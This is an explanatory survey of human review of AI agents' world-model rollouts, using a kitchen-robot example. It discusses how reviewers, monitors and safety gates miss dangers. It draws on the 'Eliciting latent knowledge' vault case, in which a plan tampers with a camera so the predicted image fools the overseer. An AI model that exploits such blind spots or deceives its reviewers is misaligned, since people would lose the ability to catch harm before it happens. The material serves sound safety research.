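# Human review of an AI agent's predicted futures

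## What a reviewer of predicted futures is asked to do

Human review of predicted futures is a proposed safety measure for AI agents that plan ahead. Such an agent uses a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change after given actions, to compare the predicted results of possible plans before it acts. A human reviewer would also look at these predictions and stop plans that lead to harm. The main appeal is that the reviewer could spot an accident in a prediction before anyone is hurt. It is not yet clear whether a real danger would still be visible by the time the prediction reaches the reviewer.

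Suppose a kitchen robot plans to carry a pan of boiling water across a room. In 98% of its possible futures, the floor stays clear and the pan reaches the counter. In the other 2%, a child walks into the robot's path. A good review would bring that 2% to a person's attention before the robot lifts the pan.

### World models and rollouts

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, describe the standard world model as a rule for moving from one state to the next: given the current state and an action, it predicts the next state, or a whole sequence of them. In simplified notation, their model is a probability distribution,

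$$P(s_1, \dots, s_H \mid s_0;\ a_1, \dots, a_H;\ g)$$

where $s_0$ is the state now, $s_1$ to $s_H$ are the predicted states, and $a_1$ to $a_H$ make up the plan, meaning the sequence of actions the agent proposes to take. The letter $g$ stands for an instruction in words ("put the pan by the sink"), and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the prediction reaches ahead. Because the output is a distribution, one plan in one kitchen has many possible futures, some much likelier than others.

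Hou and colleagues require a model's predicted future to change when the actions change, which excludes models that merely generate plausible video. A reviewer can't learn anything about a robot's plan from a convincing clip of it crossing a kitchen if the clip would look the same whichever route the robot took.

A rollout is one predicted future. To make it, the agent feeds the present state and the first action into the world model and gets back a predicted next state. It then feeds in that predicted state with the second action, and so on to the end of the plan. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) defines an N-step rollout as N applications of the world model in a row. If the model gives probabilities, each step can involve a random draw, so two rollouts of the same plan may differ. For example, the child might stay at the table in one and get up at the fourth step in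 the other.

The planner is the part of the agent that compares candidate plans and picks one. *WB-RSI* (2026) describes a current example on a humanoid robot. Software builds a small set of candidate actions, discards any that leave the workspace or match a known failure, and runs the world model to predict the camera frames that would follow each remaining action. A scorer then estimates progress from those frames, for instance how high an object rises during a grasp. If no candidate passes the checks, a general-purpose AI model chooses an action based on the current images and the history of the episode.

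Such scores can be narrow. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* scores a plan only on its final predicted state, so a rollout in which the pan swings past a child's head before landing safely on the counter scores as well as one in which nobody is nearby. A person who watches the whole rollout could catch what the score leaves out, which is probably the best practical reason to add a human reviewer.

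### The forms a rollout takes

In robotics, predicted futures are usually shown as video. This is the easiest form for a newcomer to read, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, that realistic images may hide causal and physical errors.

A simulated scene is a plainer kind of preview. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes one in which a transparent, coloured robot on the operator's screen shows the coming motion, with markers for future footsteps and colours for feasibility. Operators used previews at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where a fall could end a team's run, to inspect moves such as climbing out of a car. An animation like this plays back the robot's own planned motion, so a bystander such as a child would appear in it only if the software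 also predicted people.

Text is the natural form for predictions when the agent works with software. *MLE-World* (2026) uses a language model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, without running it. Text can also describe physical risks. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants considered whether they wanted a robot to pour corn from a bowl into a pan in their home. They read that the robot's predicted success rate was 8 in 10 and that the robot might spill the corn on the floor. Readers of such a description don't have to spot the hazards themselves, but they learn only about the ones described.

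Many world models predict a latent state, a compact set of numbers, rather than pictures or words. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used a second network to rebuild video frames from them and showed users the frames. Wang and colleagues point out that information about a hazard may be lost in the compression. They also describe models that predict only rewards and values, the quantities a planner needs for its task. These models may provide no scene to show a reviewer.

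### The proposal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so it finds out about unsafe states by entering them. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the examples of driving a mobile robot into a ditch and writing an embarrassing email to one's boss. To avoid this, the paper proposes having a person judge hypothetical behaviour generated by a learned model, and deploying the agent only once the person is satisfied. The person does not approve plans one at a time, because the judgements are used to train a reward model, a learned score for the agent to pursue. The experiments used simulated users.

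Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, with paid contractors who watched predicted video. In one test the agent had to collect apples on a platform with open edges. In the best case, a conventional agent fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training the agent on predicted video involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events. All of these were mistakes by the contractors, who sometimes fell off the edge while recording the footage from which the world model learned. The promise that no harm occurs while the person is learning therefore held only approximately, because someone had to explore the real environment before the harmless judging could begin.

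A version closer to the kitchen example puts the person inside the agent's control loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets this out as a short program. The agent proposes an action, the world model predicts ten steps ahead, and a separate checker estimates the risk. If the checker finds a definite violation, it substitutes a safe action. If it is uncertain, it sends the action to a person for approval. Otherwise the agent goes ahead. That last branch matters a great deal, because no person will see a plan that the checker confidently rates as safe. In *SafePred* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, software passes or blocks each action based on its predicted consequences.

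The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind came close to the full review in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). People watched eight-second predicted videos of robot arms and marked each as a success or a failure. The team also used the video model to look for unsafe behaviour. In one predicted video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a human hand. In another, a robot told to close a laptop closed it with scissors still inside. When the team set up both scenes with real props, the robot behaved as predicted. These are selected examples, and the tests compared versions of the robot's software before use, so nobody was approving a plan that a robot was about to carry out. Still, they show that predicted video can reveal a hazard that a reviewer could not be sure of from the opening scene and the instruction alone.

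To prevent anything, the reviewer also needs to see the right level of detail and have enough time to act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that "human in the loop" covers several quite different positions. Someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details, while someone who inspects every small step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person is just being notified and has no control. In the kitchen, the reviewer has to see the rollout before the robot sets off and be able to stop it.

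### The central assumption

Rahtz and colleagues state openly that all this assumes a human can recognise when a trajectory "contains or is heading towards an unsafe ...". Recognising an unsafe state that the trajectory already contains, such as a scalded child, takes no skill. To recognise that a trajectory is heading towards one, the reviewer must make their own forecast from the picture on the screen, for example that a child who has just slid off a chair will be in front of the robot two seconds later.

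The argument for reviewing predicted futures is that outcomes are easier to judge than actions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault whose AI system protects a diamond by operating many devices. The owner cannot follow what the devices are doing, but can look at a predicted camera image and check whether it shows the diamond still in place. Likewise, the kitchen reviewer does not have to understand joint angles or motor torques.

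The main objection comes from the same thought experiment: some sequences of actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted image would still look fine. Christiano and colleagues accept that more cameras and closer attention would help, but doubt that they would be enough against a sufficiently capable system. Similarly, Rahtz and colleagues think the assumption is likely reasonable for tasks of current practical interest, but perhaps too strong for later systems that might interfere with their own workings in ways people cannot recognise.

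Another difficulty is that some accidents have no visible lead-up. Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot gripping a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The situation is safe until the grip opens, then almost immediately becomes unsafe. A child who runs out from behind a cupboard gives similarly little warning. The assumption is therefore stronger for some hazards than for others, and it depends on the rollout as much as on the reviewer, who can only recognise a danger if the rollout shows signs of it.

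### From the danger to the verdict

The danger to the child in the kitchen can be missed at several points before the reviewer decides. The world model has to include the possibility that the child walks across. Wang and colleagues describe a failure in which a robot approaches a hidden obstacle, its internal state no longer represents the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that predictions remain unreliable for safety-critical risks, especially over longer horizons.

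If the model includes the possibility, a person or procedure has to select a rollout that contains it, because a random rollout of the pan plan shows a clear floor 98 times in 100. The display then has to show the child's movement without understating its likelihood or seriousness. The reviewer has to notice it among everything else that moves. Finally, someone has to check the reviewer's verdicts against what happened to find out how good the reviewer is.

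The success rates of the stages of review multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the world model represents 90% of real dangers, the selection step shows the reviewer half of those, and the reviewer catches three quarters of the dangers shown. The review then catches 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 34%, of real dangers. Even a perfect reviewer would raise this only to 45%.

### Scoring the reviewer

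Meteorologists have long scored yes-or-no forecasts by counting. In an example from the Developmental Testbed Center's *Binary Categorical Forecasts*, a forecast of rain is a hit if it rains and a false alarm if the day is dry. A reviewer can be scored the same way. Suppose a reviewer watches 1,000 rollouts of the pan plan, one after another, and the child walks into the path in 20 of them. The counts below are invented.

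| | Child walks into the path | Floor stays clear |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags the rollout | 15 | 49 |
| Reviewer passes the rollout | 5 | 931 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The hit rate is the share of truly dangerous cases that the reviewer flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Subtracting one from the other gives a single score:

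$$J = \text{hit rate} - \text{false-positive rate} = 0.75 - 0.05 = 0.70$$

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1, and one who guesses has a J of 0 on average. Because of the subtraction, a reviewer can't score well by giving every rollout the same answer. One who passes everything judges 980 of the 1,000 rollouts correctly, an accuracy of 98%, but has a hit rate of 0 and a J of 0. One who flags everything catches every child but also has a J of 0.

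Of the 64 flags in the table, 49 are wrong, so even a reviewer with a respectable J would usually be wrong to interrupt the robot. This happens whenever the danger is rare. The table is also based on the assumption that the rollout is accurate. If the world model had left the child out of some futures, the reviewer could score a perfect J on the clips and still approve a plan that ends in an accident.

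### The comparison with weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the closest long-running comparison. For decades forecasters have looked at futures computed from the present state of the atmosphere, decided how far to trust them, and chosen whether to issue a warning. The weather that followed showed whether they were right, which left a long record of human judgements with known outcomes. The scoring methods also carry over. J is the same measure that UCAR (2018), an American consortium for atmospheric research, lists as the Hanssen-Kuipers discriminant, and JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide written by meteorologists, notes that its methods apply easily in other fields. The main difference is that a reviewer, unlike a forecaster, has to judge whether the predicted future is harmful as well as whether it will happen. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*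 (Zou, 2026) treats prediction and the assurance of safety as separate engineering questions for much the same reason. For example, a reviewer who correctly expects the child to cross the kitchen still has to decide whether a metre is enough room between the child and a pan of boiling water.

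## Whether the predicted future contains the danger

A harmful plan can produce a harmless-looking rollout. The world model may drop a hazard during a long prediction, or may never have learned to predict that kind of hazard. The hazard may also be lost when the model's internal numbers are converted into what the reviewer sees on screen. A planner that compares many plans also tends to pick one that the model has overrated.

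### Errors at longer horizons

Each step of a rollout starts from the model's own previous prediction, so errors can accumulate, as Wang and colleagues warn. If the kitchen robot's model adds 2 cm of error to the child's distance from the robot's path at every step, then after 40 steps the rollout shows 80 cm of clearance that does not exist. The model could also drop the child from the prediction. If the child has a 95% chance of remaining at each step, about 60% of rollouts still contain the child after 10 steps, but only about 13% do after 40.

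Zhao and colleagues, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how well language models predict risks further ahead. They used recordings of AI agents doing office-style work with software tools and simulated household chores. At some point in a recording, a model had to predict whether a particular action would break a safety rule. The action could be the next one or a later one, up to the sixth in the software tasks and the third in the household tasks. The right answer came from the rest of the recording. They tested seven models, varied how much of the safety policy a model could read, and compared direct answers with step-by-step predictions.

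Several models' hit rates (which the paper calls recall) fell sharply after the first action, while their accuracy stayed fairly stable. Accuracy can stay high despite missed risks when most cases are harmless, as with the reviewer who passes every rollout of the pan plan. But one model, Qwen-AgentWorld, kept a comparatively stable hit rate when it answered directly, and some of the household results recovered at later steps. The test was harder than a plan review in one respect, because the models knew only the next action and had to guess the later ones, whereas a planner supplies the whole sequence. The hit rate might therefore fall less for a fixed plan.

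Shortening the horizon is also risky, because the harm may come after the clip ends. Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight at the Event Boundary*, filmed falling objects and had six video models continue the footage from the moment of release. The real objects landed after about 0.2 seconds. Runway Gen-4.5, a commercial video generator, showed the object starting to fall in 96% of its clips, but within the first second in only 23%. A one-second preview would usually show the object hanging in mid-air. Runway received a single still image, not the footage leading up to the release, which may explain part of the delay.

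### Failures missing from the training data

Some models in the same experiment hardly ever showed the fall. Cosmos-Predict-2.5 did not show the object falling in any of 48 clips. When the footage ended at the moment of impact instead, the object stayed frozen in 73% of the model's clips. A reviewer watching such a model's prediction for a dropped pan might see the pan stay where it is.

World models for robots have a further problem, which is that robotics teams mostly record successes. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that the model then learns something like this:

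$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{future} \mid \text{scene}) \times P_{\text{residual}}(\text{future} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action})$$

The prior is what usually happens after a scene like this, and the residual adjusts it for the particular action. If nearly every recorded grasp succeeded, the prior can outweigh the residual, so that the predicted video shows a bad grasp succeeding. Yang and colleagues call this optimism bias.

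The researchers took action sequences that work, spoiled them in six ways, such as gripping too weakly, letting go early or overshooting the object, and checked whether the predicted video still showed success. An automated judge, which agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time, scored the videos. Nine of the 12 model configurations showed the failure in less than half of the cases, and the two lowest scorers showed it in only 12.8%. Further training on one robot's mostly successful recordings made the smaller version of a model called DreamDojo worse at showing failures. The share it showed fell from 48.7% to 23.1%, while its score for completing normal tasks rose from 14% to 92%.

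Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, carried out the spoiled actions, so they knew which ones really failed. One model they tested predicts a value for each action sequence, with low values for failure. In one set of simulated tasks, it gave 79% of the 484 failures a value above 0.5, and 30.5% of the successful sequences a value of 0.5 or less. If a value of 0.5 or less counts as a flag, the hit rate is about 21% and J is about −0.10, slightly worse than guessing.

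The researchers then retrained the model on both failed and successful versions of the spoiled actions. The hit rate rose to about 70% and the false-positive rate to 38%, for a J of 0.32. Three more retrained models improved less, with hit rates as low as 57%. On a different set of tasks, the original model gave low values to nearly all failures but also to 99.7% of successes, so its J was close to 0.

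This repair requires someone to produce the failures first. A laboratory can do that safely with dropped cups, but not with boiling water spilled on a child. For the worst hazards, the training examples would have to come from simulation or from staged scenes with props, and the model would have to apply what it learned to real kitchens. Xu and colleagues found that transfer was inconsistent even between objects. Repairing the predictions for a cup did not clearly improve them for a cube.

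### Record-breaking weather

Meteorologists have measured a similar problem in AI weather models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that a model that produces a single forecast and learns by minimising squared error will learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which mutes extremes. If a video model averaged the 100 possible futures of the pan plan pixel by pixel, the two children would leave a trace at 2% strength on an otherwise clear floor, and nobody would see it.

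Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared single AI forecasts with those of a physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind around the world. They concluded that the AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes that the AI models did slightly better in an earlier comparison, which covered the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. It adds that such studies differ in their data, definitions of an extreme and scoring methods.

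Part of the disagreement is about whether a forecast that understates an extreme is a bad one. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scored models on potential accuracy, roughly the accuracy a forecast would have after an ideal statistical correction. On this measure, the AI models did better than the physics-based ones on record-breaking events. If an AI model reliably forecasts 36°C before a day of 39°C, for example, a forecaster who knows this pattern can still issue the right warning, though a newcomer who takes the number at face value can't.

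Wessel and colleagues avoided the averaging problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts meant to cover what could happen. They studied heat over land in 2022, counting a record whenever the temperature passed the local maximum for 1979 to 2017. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the European forecasting centre's physics-based ensemble. For the AI ensemble WeatherNext 2, the figure was between 9% and 17%, depending on how far ahead the forecast reached. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%.

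A learned model can therefore predict extremes well if its training rewards it for covering the range of outcomes. A reviewer should see individual futures rather than an average, but even the better ensembles missed roughly one record in ten or more. Robotics models may also predict extremes less well than the weather models did. A record temperature in London is ordinary in Madrid, so the weather models had probably learned from plenty of similar weather elsewhere. By contrast, a kitchen robot's training data may contain no examples of a child in the path of a hot pan.

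### Losses between the model and the screen

When a second network, the decoder, rebuilds pictures from a compressed latent state, a hazard can be lost in the compression or in the decoding. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a way that matters for safety. For instance, the pan reaches the counter just as well whether the child is sitting at the table or standing behind a cupboard door. If the model compresses both scenes into the same state, no decoder can recover the difference. The decoder will probably draw the more common scene, with the child at the table.

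The decoder can also fail when the internal state is accurate. If it is trained to match pixels on average, blurring something that fills 1% of the frame adds little to its training loss. Low resolution can obscure small objects too. *MinD* (Chi, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used images of 128 by 128 pixels, in which a child's hand at the edge of a kitchen would take up only a few pixels. A decoder may also add detail that the internal state doesn't support, such as a clear floor where the state is uncertain.

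MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, predicts the next internal state, the reward, the likely good moves and the long-run value of a position, and searches through these predictions to choose a move. It never reconstructs the board or the screen. In the kitchen, a reviewer of a model like this might learn that one plan scores 0.93 and another 0.88, but not whether a child is nearby. Engineers could add a decoder afterwards to produce pictures, but the internal state would contain the child only if the child had affected the rewards during training. The picture would therefore be least likely to show a hazard that the designers had forgotten to include in the reward, which is when the reviewer would most need it.

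### How the planner selects overrated plans

So far the errors have come from the world model alone. The planner makes them worse, even if the model is too pessimistic as often as it is too optimistic. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are equally good in reality. The predicted value of plan $i$ is

$$\hat{v}_i = v + e_i$$

where $v$ is the true value and $e_i$ is the prediction error, drawn independently for each plan from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because $v$ is the same for every plan, the planner simply picks the plan with the largest error. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the chosen plan looks about 2.5 too good. With 10 plans the figure would be 1.5, and with 1,000 it would be 3.2.

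Real plans differ in quality, which reduces the effect without removing it. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted values have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest predicted value among 100 plans is then about 3.5 above the average. On average, half of that is error, so the chosen plan is a good one but its value is overestimated by about 1.8.

The selection also favours plans that are poorly covered by the model's training data. Suppose that 90 of the 100 equally good plans are familiar, with prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and 10 are unfamiliar, with a standard deviation of 2. The planner will pick one of the 10 unfamiliar plans about two thirds of the time. For the kitchen robot, such a plan might be a short cut past the back door, which looks safe because nobody comes in through that door in the training data.

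*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for planners that use video models. Comparing more candidate plans makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. Drawing more rollouts of each plan averages out random variation but leaves the model's bias in place, so a reviewer who asks for ten more rollouts of the chosen plan may see the same mistake in all of them.

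Kim and colleagues also found that how convincing a predicted video looks does not show whether it will lead to a good decision. In one example, a simulated robot arm had to move its tip to a target. A sharp video showed the tip reaching the target, but the action failed when the arm carried it out. With a version of the model that had been trained differently, the video showed a blurred, ghostly arm, but the planner chose the best available action.

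They propose a check that ignores the look of the video. In simplified form, it compares the planner's choice with each alternative action $b$:

$$\text{margin}_b = (\hat{u}_{\text{chosen}} - \hat{u}_b) - \hat{\varepsilon} \times d_b$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is predicted value, $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is an estimate of the model's error, and $d_b$ is large when the training data contain little information about one of the two actions. The check marks a decision as trusted if no margin falls below a small negative tolerance. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, trusted decisions were on average 0.06 worse than the best available action, while the others were 0.38 worse. A reviewer would benefit from seeing the result of such a check next to the rollout. Disagreement between several models can serve as a similar warning. But the check can only cover the actions that the planner considered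 and the outcomes that its value measures.

### Predictions that do not drive the action

An agent does not always act on the future shown on the reviewer's screen. World action models, a recent family of robot systems, learn to predict future video and produce actions within one network, but some no longer generate the video when the robot is running. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes one such system, Fast-WAM, whose developers found that removing video from training hurt performance more than skipping it at run time. Skipping the video also saves computation, which gives developers a good reason to do so. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) discusses other systems in which the prediction shapes the network's internal representation but never appears as a picture.

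Even when a network contains predictive information, its actions may use little of it. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports this for systems that act from the current image alone and proposes extra layers to strengthen the link between prediction and action. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) tests this link by mixing noise into the predicted future or reversing its order, then measuring how much the robot's actions and success change.

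Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on software agents. The decision-makers were AI models, not human reviewers, so the results don't directly show how people use predictions, but they do show how loosely an agent's behaviour can depend on the prediction it receives. The study compared agents without predictions, agents that could consult a world model, and agents whose actions had to pass a gate like SafePred's, which blocked actions with a high predicted risk and required a revision.

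In the office-style tasks, optional advice raised the safety score for two of the four AI models and lowered it for the other two. Agents that asked for advice changed their next action about nine times out of ten, but by the study's measure at most 20% of cases became safer. The gate raised the safety score of all four models, by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. In the household tasks, it increased the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20% to 33% for one model, and reduced it for the other three. The gate also used about six times as much computing, measured in tokens of text, in the office tasks and three times as much in the household tasks.

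The researchers then altered what the gate reported. The table shows some of the results for one agent, Qwen3.5-27B, in the office tasks.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction, with gate | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced by unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction fully inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

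The agent scored highest on safety when its predictions were the reverse of the truth, because it completed very little and so had few chances to break rules. Reversing the predictions made actions originally predicted to be low-risk look risky, so the gate stopped them. The same change gave another model, Gemini-3.7-Flash, a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. The result is a good reason to always read safety scores alongside completion scores, but it is weak evidence that the agent ignored the predictions.

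The unrelated text is a cleaner test, because the gate kept its original risk judgement and only the explanation changed. Qwen's safety score did not fall, which suggests that most of the protection came from the blocking itself. The explanation seems to have helped the agent find an acceptable way to finish the task. For Gemini, unrelated text lowered both scores, so the content of a prediction affects some agents. In the sandbox test, safety violations still occurred over the full run, even though the agent received the observed outcome of each proposed action from a copy of the environment.

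In one household case, similar to the kitchen example, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug near a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model's output recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the output still mentioned the live strip but described the hazard as manageable and gave a risk of 0.45. This was below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check. The prediction included the danger, but the score did not reflect it. A person who read the full text might well have stopped the agent, which is an argument for human review.

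Reviewers can use a prediction that the agent itself didn't use, as long as the prediction follows from the action the agent will actually take. A separate world model can take the final plan as input and show its consequences, however the agent arrived at the plan. A system that generates a video and an action side by side is risky, because the video may show one movement while the robot makes another.

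### Accurate predictions of a misleading view

The failures above involve a prediction that is wrong or irrelevant. In the vault example from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the predicted image of the diamond can be accurate and still mislead, because the plan includes tampering with the camera. A more accurate world model would predict the same reassuring image, and a wider search for plans whose predicted images a person would approve of would be more likely to find one that includes the tampering.

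A predicted view can leave out a danger without any elaborate deception. If a kitchen robot lifts a pan in front of its own camera and the pan hides a child, the predicted view correctly shows the bottom of the pan and no child. A planner that marks plans down whenever a child is visible would then favor carrying the pan at that height. A second camera on the ceiling would solve this case, but not every case like it.

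The model may well represent the missing diamond internally, and the paper's title refers to the problem of getting at that knowledge. The obvious approach is to train another network, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the model's internal state, with people supplying the answers in cases they can check. But a reporter that translates what the model represents would do no better in this training than one that works out what a person looking at the camera image would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the image is misleading, and in those cases people cannot supply the right answer. Christiano and colleagues consider several training methods meant to favour the translator, and for each they describe a situation in which it could fail.

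No experiment described here shows a robot planning to avoid a camera's view. The argument matters more as planners search more widely, and it implies a limit to what better prediction alone can achieve.

### Failures that predicted video does reveal

Some evidence points the other way. Chi and colleagues tested whether people could tell from a predicted video if a robot arm would succeed at its task, using 100 simulated attempts, half of them failures. People correctly identified 37 of the 50 failures and 38 of the 50 successes, for a hit rate of 74%, a false-positive rate of 24% and a J of 0.50. In some cases, the video showed the gripper stuck or out of position before the actual failure happened.

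Often, though, the clue that an attempt would fail was a visual glitch in the video, such as an object becoming distorted, vanishing or appearing from nowhere. Glitches can be useful warnings because a model may produce them in unfamiliar situations, where the robot is also more likely to fail. But spotting glitches is a different skill from seeing a hazard, and it may stop working as video models improve. It also misses failures that involve no visible distortion. In *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation*, Oh and Yun (2026) built software that scores predicted robot videos for physical distortion. When the robot missed an object completely, nothing touched and nothing was distorted, so the failed attempt received a clean score. A video of a robot failing to notice a child could also show no distortion until the moment of contact.

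Whether a predicted video shows a failure also depends heavily on what the model has learned. Xu and colleagues asked three people outside the author team to judge predicted videos of 15 action sequences that had failed on a real robot arm. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 of the 15, and in none after the model had trained on deliberately spoiled actions. The test involved one robot moving one cup, but it suggests that predicted video can show failures much more reliably when the training data include them.

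## Choosing which predicted futures people see

A reviewer can miss a danger that the world model predicts correctly, simply because most rollouts don't contain it. In the pan example, the child walks into the robot's path in 2% of rollouts. If the reviewer watches $n$ random rollouts, the chance of seeing this at least once is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

A reviewer who watches 20 rollouts has about a 33% chance of seeing the danger, so about two reviewers in three would see only clear floors. A 95% chance requires 149 rollouts, which would take about 20 minutes to watch at eight seconds each. If the danger appeared in only one rollout in 1,000, the reviewer would need 2,995 rollouts and more than six hours for the same chance.

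Rahtz and colleagues had the same problem in their apple-collecting experiment. The agent ate an apple in only about 10 of the first 500 random rollouts, also 2%. An agent that learned from simple labels ("good", "unsafe" or "neutral") struggled to eat even one apple, and the researchers blamed the shortage of examples.

Computers can generate thousands of rollouts, but nobody can watch them all before the robot moves. A person or a program therefore has to choose which ones to show.

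| Futures shown | What the reviewer of the pan plan would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | A clear floor every time | Rare dangers never appear |
| Random | The child in the path in about 1 clip in 50 | Finding a rare danger takes too many clips |
| Most uncertain | Whatever the models disagree about | The models may agree about a danger, or disagree about trivia |
| Worst found by search | The child walking into the path | The danger may look commoner than it is, or be impossible |
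| Picked by the agent | Probably a future in which the plan works | The agent's mistakes affect the choice |

### Rules for picking clips

One option is to let the reviewer ask for particular clips. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that searches a library of recorded clips for those matching a description the viewer builds from menus. In a driving simulation, for example, a viewer can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. In a user study, people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding an agent's faults this way than with a fixed summary. Someone reviewing the kitchen robot could ask for every rollout in which the child ends up in front of the robot, and would get about 200 out of 10,000. But an expert has to choose the menu items in advance, and reviewers can only ask about dangers they think of.

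A program can also look for the moments when a mistake would cost the most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) describes a method called HIGHLIGHTS, which measures the importance of a state $s$ as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. With the child in the path, stopping might be worth 5 and walking on −50, a difference of 55. On a clear floor, the two actions might be worth 8 and 10, a difference of 2, so the method would pick the clip with the child. However, if the agent never learned that scalding a child is bad, the difference will be small in both cases, and the clip with the child will rank no higher than one of an empty kitchen. A variant of the method also keeps near-identical moments from filling the summary.

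*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) considers what to show a person who can stop an agent, contrasting clips that represent the agent's overall behaviour with clips in which the outcomes of different actions are highly uncertain. The uncertain clips are probably more useful for a safety review, because a pan-carrying robot's typical behaviour is uneventful. But uncertainty is a poor measure of danger, since several models may agree that the child will step in front of the robot yet disagree about which end of the counter the pan will land on.

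The clips that people compare can also be rollouts that the agent generates while planning, as in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023). This takes little extra computation and shows people behaviour that the agent is considering. However, the rollout that the agent ranked highest is a bad choice for a final check, because planners tend to pick plans that the model has overrated.

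### How ReQueST searches for futures

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, took a more active approach. Their method, ReQueST (short for reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), constructs the futures that a person's judgement would improve the agent most. It works as follows:

1. The agent takes random actions in its training environment, with no person involved. From the recordings, software trains a model of starting situations and a dynamics model, which is another name for a world model. Together they give a probability $p(\tau)$ for any trajectory $\tau$, meaning a sequence of states and actions.
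2. The software searches for trajectories worth asking about. The user labels each step of them as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels. Their average prediction becomes the reward model, with a fixed reward for each label. In one test, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10.
4. The search and the labelling repeat until the user is satisfied with the reward model. Only then does the agent start work, using the dynamics model and the reward model to plan.

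In each round, the search produces one trajectory for each of four objectives:

- Uncertainty: the networks disagree about the trajectory as much as possible.
- High predicted reward: the reward model rates the trajectory as excellent. If the user disagrees, they have found a mistake that the agent would have exploited.
- Low predicted reward: the reward model rates the trajectory as terrible, so the user can confirm or correct its idea of danger.
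- Novelty: the trajectory is unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

A search that pursued only these objectives could produce nonsense, so ReQueST also rewards realism. It looks for the trajectory with the highest value of

$$\text{objective}(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. The table below applies the formula to the pan plan, with invented danger scores as the objective.

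| Future | Probability | Danger score | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The floor stays clear | 0.98 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **0.9** |
| The child walks into the path | 0.02 | 10 | 10.0 | **8.0** | −1.7 |
| A child appears from thin air | One in a billion | 12 | **12.0** | 1.6 | −50.2 |

With λ at 0, the search picks an impossible event, which a reviewer would rightly ignore. At 0.5 it picks the real danger, and at 3 it goes back to the clear floor. The designer's choice of λ can therefore determine whether the reviewer sees a useful warning.

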